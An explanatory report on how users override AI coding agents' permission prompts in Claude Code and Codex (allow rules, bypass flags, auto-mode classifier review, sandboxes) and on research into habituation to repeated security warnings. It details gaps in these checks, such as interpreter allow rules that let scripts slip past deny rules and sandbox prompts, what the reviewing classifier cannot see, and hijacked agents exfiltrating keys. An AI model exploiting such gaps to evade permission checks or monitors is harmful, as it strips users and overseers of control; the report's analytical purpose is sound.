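# How users override the safety protections of AI agents, and whether repeated prompts wear out their attention

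## What an AI agent's permission prompts are and how users switch them off

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things on a user's behalf. Because a wrong action can destroy work or leak data, many agents stop before some actions and show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny that action. The user can override this protection by allowing the action or by telling the agent to stop asking. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works.

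Permission prompts protect users only if they read them. One coding task can produce dozens of prompts, most of them probably for harmless actions, and security researchers have long suspected that people stop reading warnings they see too often. Whether that happens with AI agents depends partly on how often an agent prompts the user and which protections each answer switches off. Both differ between products and changed a good deal during 2026.

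### One session, three prompts

A developer might ask Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to find out why a web shop's tests are failing and then tidy up the project. In Manual mode, which leaves approvals to her, the agent first asks to read a server log stored outside the project on her machine, then to run the test suite with `npm test`, and finally to run `rm -rf old-build`, which permanently deletes a folder and everything in it. Reading a log inside the project would not have triggered a prompt because, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, shell commands and file changes need approval but reading project files does not.

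Anthropic's documentation shows the permission prompt for a test run as a small box with a description ("Run the test suite"), the command and four possible answers. The user can answer "Yes" or "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for anything that might follow. The user can also say yes and switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. If the user answers "No" without adding a comment, the agent stops and waits, whereas an approval lets it continue.

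### How far each override reaches

The first three answers are next to each other in the box and take about the same effort to choose, but they differ greatly in how much they allow. Claude Code also has two broader overrides that are not in the box.

| Override | What it lets through | What still stops the agent | When protection returns |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| One action | The command on the screen | Every protection, from the next action on | At once |
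| Allow rule | Every later command that fits the saved pattern | Rules that forbid a command or force a prompt; special checks on sensitive files and folders | When someone deletes the rule |
| Session bypass | Nearly everything | Rules that forbid or force a prompt; a check on the most destructive deletions | When the session ends or the user changes mode |
| Lasting default | Whatever the chosen mode lets through, in every new session | Whatever that mode leaves in place | When the user or an administrator changes the setting |

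When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule in a settings file in the project, and the rule applies to every future session there, with no expiry date. Permission to edit files without asking lasts only until the session ends. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the answer would allow, and when the agent chains several commands together, it saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval. A rule that forbids a command always overrides one that allows it. Wang and colleagues find that, across the industry, "always allow" clicks keep widening what an agent may do, and that no product they examined has a principled way to narrow it again.

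A user turns on session bypass by launching Claude Code with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`; it cannot be turned on partway through an ordinary session. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments, such as a container or a virtual machine, where the agent cannot damage the host computer. The first time, a dialog asks the user to accept responsibility for what the agent does unchecked. Once the user accepts, Claude Code records the answer and normally skips the dialog in later sessions.

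A few protections remain even in bypass mode. If the agent tries to delete the user's home folder or the root of the disk, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. After three such prompts expire unanswered, it refuses further attempts without showing a prompt until the user sends a new message. Users can remove this prompt too, with a setting whose name begins `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY`. The folder `old-build` is not on the list of critical locations, so in bypass mode the agent would delete it without asking.

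A mode between Manual and bypass automatically accepts file edits and common file commands, such as `rm`, inside the project. Under this mode, the user in the example session would get a prompt for the test run but not for the deletion, the only one of the three steps that can't be undone.

A user can make any of these modes permanent by setting it as the default in their personal settings. Claude Code ignores bypass or auto mode when it is set in a project's own settings files, so a downloaded project cannot switch off a user's prompts.

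### Why "allow any Python command" allows everything

Some allow rules permit as much as session bypass does, though they look much narrower. Suppose the developer is tired of approving small Python scripts and adds the rule `Bash(python:*)`, which lets any command that begins with `python` run without a prompt. Python runs whatever code the agent gives it, and that code can delete folders, send files over the network or start any other program on the machine.

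Her other protections do not make up for this, because most of them match the text of a command. A rule against `rm` does not match a Python script that deletes the same folder. Rules that forbid reading a certain file cover the agent's own file tools and commands that Claude Code recognises, but Anthropic warns that they do not apply to a script that opens the file itself. The check on critical folders looks only for `rm` and `rmdir`. The rule also stays in the settings file after a bypass session would have ended.

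Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls such rules, for Python or the JavaScript interpreter Node, "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every shell command. In June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had one. Auto mode suspends these rules while it is on and restores them when the user leaves it. Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a similar mode that does the same, according to its guide, *Auto Mode*. That two makers suspend their users' saved rules suggests that such rules can be weak evidence of what a user meant to permit.

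### Sandboxing

A sandbox confines the agent's commands to a closed environment, so a bad command does less harm whether or not anyone read it first. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces the limits. Commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and can reach only internet domains the user has allowed. An agent needs both restrictions. Anthropic explains that a hijacked agent could send out the user's private login keys if only its file access were limited, and could alter system files to regain network access if only its network access were limited.

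When the sandbox is on, Claude Code can run most commands inside it without asking, so the prompts for `npm test` disappear. The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, not the agent's file-editing tools or its connections to outside services. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In Manual mode, the retry triggers a prompt with "unsandboxed" in the title. Bypass mode skips this prompt, and so does a matching allow rule, so the developer's Python rule would let a script run outside the sandbox without a prompt. A strict setting forbids these retries.

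### Automated review: Claude Code's auto mode

In automated review, a model decides whether an action may run. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then allows reading and ordinary edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a separate model with written instructions about what to block. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter, tuned to err towards blocking. The model reasons through the case at length only if the filter flags the action, and this second stage clears many false alarms.

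The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some context. For example, if the agent names a job to cancel, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the name or guessed it.

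By default auto mode blocks, among many other things:

- downloading code from the internet and running it straight away
- sending sensitive data to outside destinations
- releasing changes to a live service
- mass deletion in cloud storage
- destroying files that existed before the session
- force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project.

It allows file operations in the project folder, the installation of software the project already lists, and web requests that only read.

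Anthropic divides the prohibitions into soft and hard denials. A listed exception overrides a soft denial, and so does a user's request for that exact action. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. Neither an exception nor a request overrides a hard denial. The built-in hard denial covers sending data such as code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who still wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

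In the example session, the first read outside the project prompts the developer to choose whether to keep allowing such reads. The tests should run without a prompt. The deletion should be blocked, because `old-build` existed before the session and "tidy up" does not name it. The agent receives the reason and can look for another way. If the developer writes that it should delete `old-build`, the block can lift. The last two outcomes are not guaranteed, because a model interprets these rules and misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

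After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, it pauses and ordinary permission prompts return. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users cannot change these thresholds. In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer a prompt, so the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions would start in auto mode from 14 August. One of its reasons was that manual review "can become habitual". People who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. On 22 October the company extended the change to most of its other Claude apps, starting the following week. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode was the built-in starting mode for interactive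 Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, except in organisations with a special configuration for health data. Claude Code starts unattended runs in Manual mode and refuses any action that would need approval.

A user who has never changed a setting therefore now sees few permission prompts, and these tend to follow several blocked actions or concern something she asked to check. Evidence about people who approved every command by hand describes a setup that is no longer usual in this product.

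### Codex, and what administrators can lock

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox. According to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it has no network access by default, and the operating system typically lets it write only to the current workspace. OpenAI lists three common approval policies. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going outside it. Under `never`, it does not ask. Full access, OpenAI's term for combining `never` with no sandbox, is the counterpart of Claude Code's session bypass.

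Codex also has automated review, but sends fewer actions to it. The reviewing agent judges requests to cross the sandbox boundary, such as an edit outside the permitted folders or a visit to a new website, but not routine actions that the sandbox already permits. This difference matters for users' attention because a prompt in Codex's `on-request` policy usually concerns an action outside the sandbox, whereas a prompt in Claude Code's Manual mode may concern only another run of the tests. Wang and colleagues report that another coding agent, Aider, has no sandbox.

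Organisations can take some of these choices away from their staff. In Claude Code, administrators can disable bypass mode and auto mode, forbid particular commands and make their own list the only source of permission rules. If they only set a default mode, users can still switch to another. A developer can also override the organisation's soft denials by adding a personal exception, so Anthropic recommends that administrators who need certainty use rules that apply before the classifier runs.

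Codex also distinguishes defaults, which a user may change, from requirements, which override them. The interface rejects any choice that conflicts with a requirement. An administrator can restrict which approval policies and sandbox modes staff may use. In one of OpenAI's examples, a requirement forces a prompt whenever the agent starts a shell, a program that, like Python, runs whatever code it is given. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the organisation's instructions to the automated reviewer also take precedence over the user's. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits only the two confined sandbox modes, not full access.

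### Five routes to the same click

Makers of AI agents often attribute unread approvals to "approval fatigue". Anthropic uses the phrase for people who "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", which describes the outcome but not the cause. The developer could be pressing "Yes" for at least five different reasons.

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. By the fortieth prompt to run tests, a user looks at the command without taking it in.

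A *habit* is a learned action that a familiar cue triggers with little thought. A user acting out of habit presses Enter when a permission prompt appears, before looking at it. If the maker moved "Yes" to the bottom of the list, the user would probably make mistakes for a day or two.

*Fatigue* is a loss of attention caused by long effort and reversed by rest. For example, a user at the end of a ten-hour day approves `rm -rf old-build` without reading it, but would have read it the next morning.

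*Justified trust* is reliance that the user has good grounds for. For example, a user may be working on a spare copy of the code in a disposable container with no network connection. No command can do damage that matters there, so she sensibly doesn't spend time on the prompts.

In *deliberate disregard*, a user pays attention to the prompt, understands the risk, and approves the action anyway. For example, she reads a prompt to delete a folder and realises that it may hold the only copy of last month's release, but allows the deletion because she needs the disk space for a demonstration in ten minutes.

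Claude Code receives the same "Yes" each time, and anyone who counts approvals adds one to the same total.

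## Why people might stop reading repeated prompts

People may approve a prompt without reading it because they are habituated to it, because they have seen a long run of false alarms, because they reasonably decide that reading it isn't worth the effort, or because they have learned to trust the agent from its record. These four explanations are the ones developed enough to predict how people would react to, say, a week's holiday or a redesigned prompt, and their predictions differ.

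### Habituation

A cat turns its head when a bell rings nearby, but if the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less often and less far. Davis and Egger use this example in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* to show that habituation is a form of learning. The cat may turn to the bell again after a mouse runs past, so tired ears or neck muscles don't explain the decline.

Thompson and Spencer listed nine regular features of habituation in 1966, from studies of many species. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth, on long-term effects. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes the revised list in full. The left column below paraphrases that list, and the right column applies it to the developer who approves Claude Code's commands by hand.

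| Feature of habituation | Prediction for permission prompts |
| :--- | :--- |
| The response declines with repetition, often steeply at first, then levels off | She loses most of her attention over the first few prompts |
| It recovers at least partly after a pause | She reads the first prompts after a weekend more carefully |
| After each recovery it declines faster | Her Monday attention runs out sooner every week |
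| Frequent repetition speeds the decline | Forty prompts in an hour dull her attention sooner than forty in a week |
| Weak stimuli lose their effect faster than intense ones | She tunes out a small grey box sooner than a full-screen red one |
| Repetition still has effects after the response has levelled off | Prompts she approves without looking delay her recovery |
| The decline spreads to similar stimuli | She overlooks `rm -rf old-build` because it appears in the same box as `npm test` |
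| A different stimulus revives the response | After an unexpected alarm sound, she reads the next ordinary prompt |
| The reviving stimulus loses its power with use | If the alarm sounds at every prompt, it stops helping |
| Some of the decline can last for days or weeks | She starts her second day less attentive than her first |

Researchers worked out these features of habituation mainly by studying reflexes, such as a rat's startle, and reading a command is not a reflex. A user can't completely ignore a permission prompt, because the agent waits for an answer, but her attention to the text could habituate. That would not by itself make her press "Yes", though she has a reason to prefer "Yes" because "No" stops the work. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues make this distinction in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, placing habituation at the stage of attention and habit at the stage of behaviour.

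The effect of frequency is also more complicated than the table suggests. Davis and Egger describe experiments in which animals' responses fell faster when the stimuli came close together. But when the researchers later tested all the animals at the same interval, those that had received widely spaced stimuli responded less. If attention to prompts works the same way, spacing out the same number of prompts would keep users alert for longer within a session but might make them less attentive in the long run. Removing needless prompts avoids that trade-off.

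One model of habituation, by the psychologist Allan Wagner, explains why a pause restores only part of the response. It treats the mental representation of a stimulus as a set of elements, which can be inactive, active or temporarily unavailable. In the simulations by Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues, a stimulus activates 80% of the inactive elements. At each later moment, 10% of the active elements become unavailable and 2% of the unavailable ones become inactive again. If the stimulus returns after 32 moments, many elements are still unavailable, so the peak response is about half the original. A long pause removes this effect completely. But the model also assumes that the surroundings become associated with the stimulus. The surroundings alone then make the stimulus expected, which weakens the response even weeks later.

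If this second process is at work, the developer should notice prompts better on an unfamiliar machine than in her usual terminal, where she has approved hundreds of them. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the context in which it developed.

People habituate to things on screens as well as to noises. In *Anticipatory and reactive mechanisms of habituation to visual distractors*, Burleson, Turatto and colleagues (2025) asked participants whether a grid held more black or white dots, and flashed a checkerboard to one side on 40% of trials. The flash slowed their answers at first, but had no reliable effect in the second half of the experiment. *Habituation to visual onsets is affected by local and global distractors rate* reports that more frequent flashes produce stronger habituation. The flash in these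 experiments was irrelevant to the task, so participants had good reason to ignore it. A permission prompt sometimes matters, so people might pay more attention to it.

### False alarms and rare dangers

The "cry wolf" effect, named after the fable, occurs when people stop responding to alarms because earlier ones were false. An extreme case is the certificate error, the warning a browser shows when a website fails to prove its identity. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) reports that nearly all of these errors came from legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates. Fake sites set up to steal passwords mostly avoided the warning by using no certificate at all. Herley found no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm.

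In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval to run `npm test` without having detected any danger, so the prompt is not quite an alarm. But the developer still stops, looks and finds nothing wrong, as she would with a false alarm. If false alarms are what make her less careful, the proportion of prompts that are dangerous matters more than the number of prompts. Doubling both the harmless and the dangerous prompts should then leave her about as careful as before. If habituation is the cause, doubling them should make her less careful.

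Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates two reasons why a reviewer might let a dangerous action through. She may be unable to tell it from a harmless one, or she may want more evidence before she objects. The theory calls the ability to tell them apart sensitivity (d′) and the amount of evidence she requires the criterion (c). If H is the detection rate, F is the share of harmless actions she blocks, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

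d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 would block 84% of dangerous actions and 16% of harmless ones. If her criterion rose to 1, she would block only 50% of dangerous actions and 2% of harmless ones, even though she could still tell the two apart equally well. The change is understandable because it reduces false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, she would stop the agent unnecessarily about 23 times in 1,000 prompts with a criterion of 1, compared with about 160 times with a criterion of 0.

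People do shift in this direction when targets become rare. Much of the evidence comes from visual search, in which participants look for a target among other items, as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported the largest effects, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

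Participants became even more reluctant to report a target when they learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback was usually that they had correctly found nothing. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, they instead start to count borderline cases as members of a category as it becomes rarer.

A user of an AI agent gets lopsided feedback. When she approves a command and nothing breaks, she learns that approval was safe, but when she denies one, it never runs and she may not find out whether it would have done harm. If an approved command leaks a password without her noticing, she may count that as a success. By analogy with the search experiments, this feedback should raise her criterion.

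People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials. The T appeared in 10% of trials for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. Those who saw few targets missed more of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained most of the difference. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity probably has some direct effect.

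They gave no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues find a smaller criterion shift without feedback, so both explanations may be right in different settings. The difference matters in practice because a rest should help a user whose mind has wandered, but it gives a user who believes dangerous prompts are rare no reason to change her view.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also appears in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including a second searcher and forced slower responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people detect more rare targets. It also produced more false alarms, as a lower criterion (a greater readiness to report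 a target) would. However, Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay reduced the criterion shift.

How far these results apply to permission prompts is uncertain. A participant in a search experiment has no other task, whereas the developer is trying to fix a web shop. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets on 2% to 5% of trials, and dangerous prompts may be much rarer.

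### When not reading is reasonable

Herley's main argument is that users who ignore security advice are often right to do so. Following advice takes effort from everyone, every day, but helps only the few people whom an attack would otherwise have harmed. If the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and an attack does harm H, the advice is worth following only when

cost of following it < Δp × H

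If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours, even advice that prevents every attack must take each user less than a second a day to save more time than it takes. Herley applies the same test to phishing, in which fake websites collect passwords. At the time, phishing caught about 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long.

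Herley argues that security experts tend to justify their advice by the worst case, while users respond to the average case, in which nothing happens. He adds that banks usually refunded stolen money, so customers who took more care would mostly have been saving the banks' money.

The arithmetic is stronger than Herley's inference from people's behaviour. Because so many users don't follow security advice, he infers that they have judged it not worth the effort. But people who had merely stopped noticing the warnings would ignore them too. A user can also be right to skip a warning without having weighed the effort against the benefit.

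The same test applies to permission prompts. Assume that reading one properly takes 10 seconds, that 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that reading catches 80% of the dangerous ones, and that a user who doesn't read approves everything. Reading then pays only if the average harm from a dangerous action exceeds

10 / (0.001 × 0.8) = 12,500 seconds

or about three and a half hours of work. If the agent works on a copy of the project and any mistake takes twenty minutes to undo, the developer loses time by reading every prompt. If 1 prompt in 50 is dangerous, the threshold falls to 625 seconds, about ten minutes, and she should read them.

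She could also read selectively. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts involve deletion or sending data, and the dangerous one is always among them. If she glances at every prompt for one second and gives those 50 another ten seconds each, she spends 1,500 seconds instead of 10,000. Reading is then worth the time if the average harm exceeds 1,875 seconds, or about half an hour. A user trying to save time would therefore approve test runs quickly and slow down for `rm`. This only works if she still notices `rm` at a glance, and habituation could prevent that.

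A single irreversible loss can make reading every prompt worthwhile. Suppose 99 out of 100 dangerous actions take half an hour to repair, but the hundredth destroys 500 hours of work that nobody has backed up. The average harm is then about 5.5 hours, enough that reading every prompt saves time overall. The developer is unlikely to learn this from experience, because at 50 prompts a day and 250 working days a year, she would meet the catastrophic action about once in eight years. Until then, she would see only mistakes that take half an hour to repair. An average also understates a loss she could never recover from, such as one that closes her business, because no amount of saved time would make up for it.

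Harm to other people widens the gap between what suits the user and what is best overall. If an unread approval exposes the passwords of 1,000 customers, the developer might spend two hours dealing with it, and each customer half an hour changing passwords. Her own loss is 7,200 seconds, below the threshold of 12,500, so she would still save time by not reading, but the customers would lose 500 hours in total. Herley complained that experts treat users' time as if it had no value. Here the user treats other people's time that way, so an employer or the customers might reasonably want a stop that she would prefer to switch off.

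### Learned trust

In practice, the developer has to judge the risk from the commands she has seen, because nobody tells her that 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Each harmless command is some evidence that the agent is safe, so it can be sensible to check less as that evidence grows.

How much less depends on the length of the record. If each action has the same independent chance p of being dangerous, the chance of seeing n safe ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% if p is more than about 3/n. After 1,000 safe commands, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 are dangerous. At that upper limit, reading is worth the time if the average harm is equivalent to more than about 70 minutes of work. Her record could justify skipping prompts whose mistakes are quick to repair, but not those that could delete the only copy of something.

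The calculation also assumes that the next action resembles the earlier ones. A thousand successful test runs are weak evidence that the agent's first deletion will be safe, or that it will act safely after reading a web page where an attacker has planted instructions. An update to the underlying model may make part of the record obsolete. Any action whose harm she never discovered also appears in the record as a success.

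The feedback experiments offer some indirect support for learned trust, because they show that people change what they look for based on the outcomes they see. The experiments do not show that people come to trust a particular agent. If people do, they should still trust it when they switch from the terminal to a phone app, where the prompts look different. Habituation, however, should weaken after the switch because the setting and the prompts' appearance have changed.

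### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same person. The developer might start skipping prompts for good reasons and later miss one she would have wanted to read. Several explanations also lead to the same prediction in some conditions. If she is more careful after a night's sleep, she may have recovered from habituation, stopped daydreaming or become less tired. Showing a prompt with a new appearance late in a long session is a better test, because a habituated user should notice it but an exhausted one probably won't. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) used similar reasoning to rule out general fatigue in a brain-imaging study, *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*.

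A rise in the stakes can help show why a user stopped reading prompts only if she can learn of it without reading them, such as from a colleague who tells her that the agent now has access to the live customer database. A user who skips prompts to save effort should then read more. Someone who objects too rarely because dangers are rare might also improve, since, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. A habituated user may still overlook a familiar prompt even if she wants to be careful.

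| Explanation | After a break | After a change of appearance | After a bad outcome | When the stakes rise |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Habituation | Attention partly returns, then fades faster than before | Attention returns, but less with each further change | Attention to all prompts returns briefly | Little change if the prompt looks the same |
| False alarms and rare dangers | Little change, unless her mind had been wandering | Little lasting change | She blocks more actions, harmless ones included, until safe prompts pile up again | She blocks more if a miss now costs her more |
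| Reasonable economy | No change | No change, unless the new design is quicker to read | She reads more only if she learns that the risk or harm is greater than she thought | She reads more, mainly the prompts that could do serious harm |
| Learned trust | No change, unless the agent has changed meanwhile | No change if she knows it is the same agent | She checks this agent more, especially on similar actions | She checks more where the agent has no record |

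## Experiments on attention to repeated warnings

If habituation makes users miss dangerous prompts, their attention should fade with repetition, partly return after a break, and last longer when the prompt changes its appearance. Several experiments have tested these predictions by measuring brain activity, eye movements or mouse speed, and some also recorded whether people made worse decisions. Most of the experiments come from one group of researchers, many of them at Brigham Young University. They used security warnings and similar requests on ordinary computers and phones, not prompts from AI agents.

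### Brain activity and mouse movements

Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, tested "polymorphic" warnings, which keep changing their appearance. They scanned 25 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses blood oxygen to estimate activity in each part of the brain. In areas related to attention, the response faded less for the changing warnings than for conventional ones. Of the 12 variations the group had designed, the four that held attention best were a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom.

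A second experiment used those four variations with 80 people on their own computers. The researchers tracked mouse movements, on the theory that people who are less attentive to a warning move across it faster. Participants again habituated less to the changing warnings. But mouse speed is an indirect measure, because users who have learned where the button is will also move faster, whether or not they read the text.

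The group's studies disagree somewhat about whether warnings lose attention faster than other things on a screen. *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2014) found that the brain's response faded for both warnings and ordinary software images, but more for warnings. Kirwan and colleagues later showed 22 people 20 warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary programs, six times each. The brain's response kept falling over all six showings. In the areas that reacted more strongly to warnings, it fell about equally for warnings and screenshots, although the responses to the two declined differently in part of the visual system. Neither result suggests that people keep noticing a message just because it concerns danger.

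Kirwan and colleagues also found that activity in a network of brain areas associated with mind wandering rose with repetition. Habituation and mind wandering may therefore be two aspects of the same decline in attention.

### Five days in the scanner

A decline within one session would matter less if people recovered overnight, so Vance and colleagues scanned the same people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. They recruited 16 people but lost one to a scanner fault. Each day, the remaining 15 saw 260 images for three seconds each. These included 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 whose appearance changed, each shown four times a day. Participants rated how severe each warning was. The researchers added new screenshots every day to tell habituation from tiredness.

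Participants' eyes rested on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the number of these fixations by about 0.31 for a fixed warning and about 0.20 for a changing one. Overnight, participants regained an average of 0.37 fixations, roughly half of what they had lost during a day. Vance and colleagues report a small effect size for this recovery (d = 0.23), and dividing the average recovery by its standard deviation gives an even smaller one, 0.12.

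Habituation theory also predicts that attention runs out sooner after each recovery, but the experiment provides little evidence about this. Vance and colleagues tested a related idea, that each night restores less attention than the one before. They count the eye-tracking data as support, but the reported statistic (χ² = 2.64, with one degree of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, and the brain scans showed no reliable change. Changing warnings held attention better than fixed ones because attention to them declined more slowly, not because it recovered better overnight.

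Fifteen people is a small sample for comparing fixed and changing warnings, the comparison that matters most to designers. The researchers had estimated from a pilot study that four participants would be enough to detect the effect of repetition, which is large. The difference between the two kinds of warning is subtler. It appeared in eight brain regions, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.08 in seven of them.

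The number of publications also makes the evidence look broader than it is. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues) describes the same five-day experiment with the same 15 people. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) had reported a brain-imaging and a mouse-tracking experiment on warnings that change in appearance, with the same outcome as the 2016 article. A replication of the imaging results by an independent laboratory would add more than another paper from the group.

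### Three weeks of app permissions

People can barely glance at a familiar warning and still make the right choice because they recognise it and know what to do. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment to test whether decisions also got worse, using students' own Android phones. Of the 134 students who started, the analysis included the 102 who took part for at least seven days.

The researchers built an app store and told the students that it belonged to somebody else. Every weekday for three weeks, each student had to install and rank three apps. Before an installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse: charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording sound at any time and selling their browsing data. They saw about five warnings a day, and 37% of the warnings listed one of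 these four permissions.

Fifty-five students saw a warning that always looked the same, and 47 saw one that changed every time. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at first. After three weeks, the students who saw the fixed warning refused 55%, and those who saw the changing warning refused 76%.

Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles an agent's permission prompt. The box stayed the same while the text inside it varied, most requests were harmless, and students who refused had to find another app before they could finish. The odds that students refused at their first risky warning were also about 2.2 times as high after a break of at least a day, though that estimate is imprecise. The improvement after a break and the benefit of new appearances both point to habituation rather than learned trust or a reasonable wish to save effort.

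Other causes may still have contributed. No app did any harm, so the students may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had the same harmless experience, yet the group with changing warnings stayed more careful. The difference in warnings explains the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, but not the 11-point drop in the group with changing warnings. False alarms could explain that drop and a similar part of the decline in the other group.

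Some students may also have read the request and installed the app anyway. In a survey at the end, students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, against 2.0 for the safe ones, so they still knew which requests were dangerous. The experiment recorded what they installed but not where they looked, so it can't distinguish a student who missed the words "Delete your photos" from one who read them but wanted to finish the day's task.

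It is also unclear whether the benefit came from varying the warning or from using more striking designs. Half of the variations in the field experiment were animated, while the fixed warning was plain. Both groups began at the same level, so the striking designs don't seem to have made people more careful at first. They could still have slowed the decline, because people get used to intense stimuli more slowly than to weak ones. A third group that saw the same animated warning every time would have helped to settle this.

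### Whether a changing appearance keeps working

In the field experiment, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7% when the design was fixed and 1.2% when it changed. Changing the design slowed the decline by more than half but did not stop it, even with a new set of variations every four days.

If the decline had continued at that rate, the students with changing warnings would have fallen from 76% to 55% after about 80 more warnings. At five each weekday, that would take a little over three weeks. A developer who approves 50 commands a day would see 80 prompts before the end of her second day. This is only an extrapolation, and people may respond to the number of days as well as the number of prompts. But it gives little reason to expect that varying the colours and animations would keep a heavy user of an AI agent alert for months.

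Evidence on longer-term effects is scarce. *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms* (Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera, 2026) reviewed 17 experiments and field studies of how people respond to security warnings. None tested whether an effect persisted over time or carried over to new situations. The review searched for studies that use terms such as "learning" and "training", so its sample doesn't represent all research on warnings.

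### When routine notifications look like warnings

Habituation can spread to similar stimuli, so a person might tune out a warning she has never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 600 people recruited online. The participants looked at web pages and sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, a small notification showed their score, and they had to click "continue".

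Half of the participants saw a security warning in place of the score after their first picture, before any notifications, and the other half saw one after 14 notifications. Each person finished after one warning, so nobody could habituate to the warning itself. Some participants saw a request for their location or for permission to install a browser extension, both of which looked much like the score notification. Others saw a message about saving a program or opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs that can carry malicious code), both of which looked quite different from it.

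| Message | Resembles the notification? | Proceeded, no notifications first | Proceeded, after 14 notifications |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Location request | Yes, closely | 25% | 46% |
| Browser extension | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Saving a program | No | 3% | 3% |
| Spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |

The percentages follow from the odds that Vance and colleagues report. The odds of proceeding rose 2.6-fold for the location request and 1.95-fold for the extension. The second increase is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval, 0.89 to 4.24, includes 1, which would mean no effect. The odds did not change reliably for either of the dissimilar messages.

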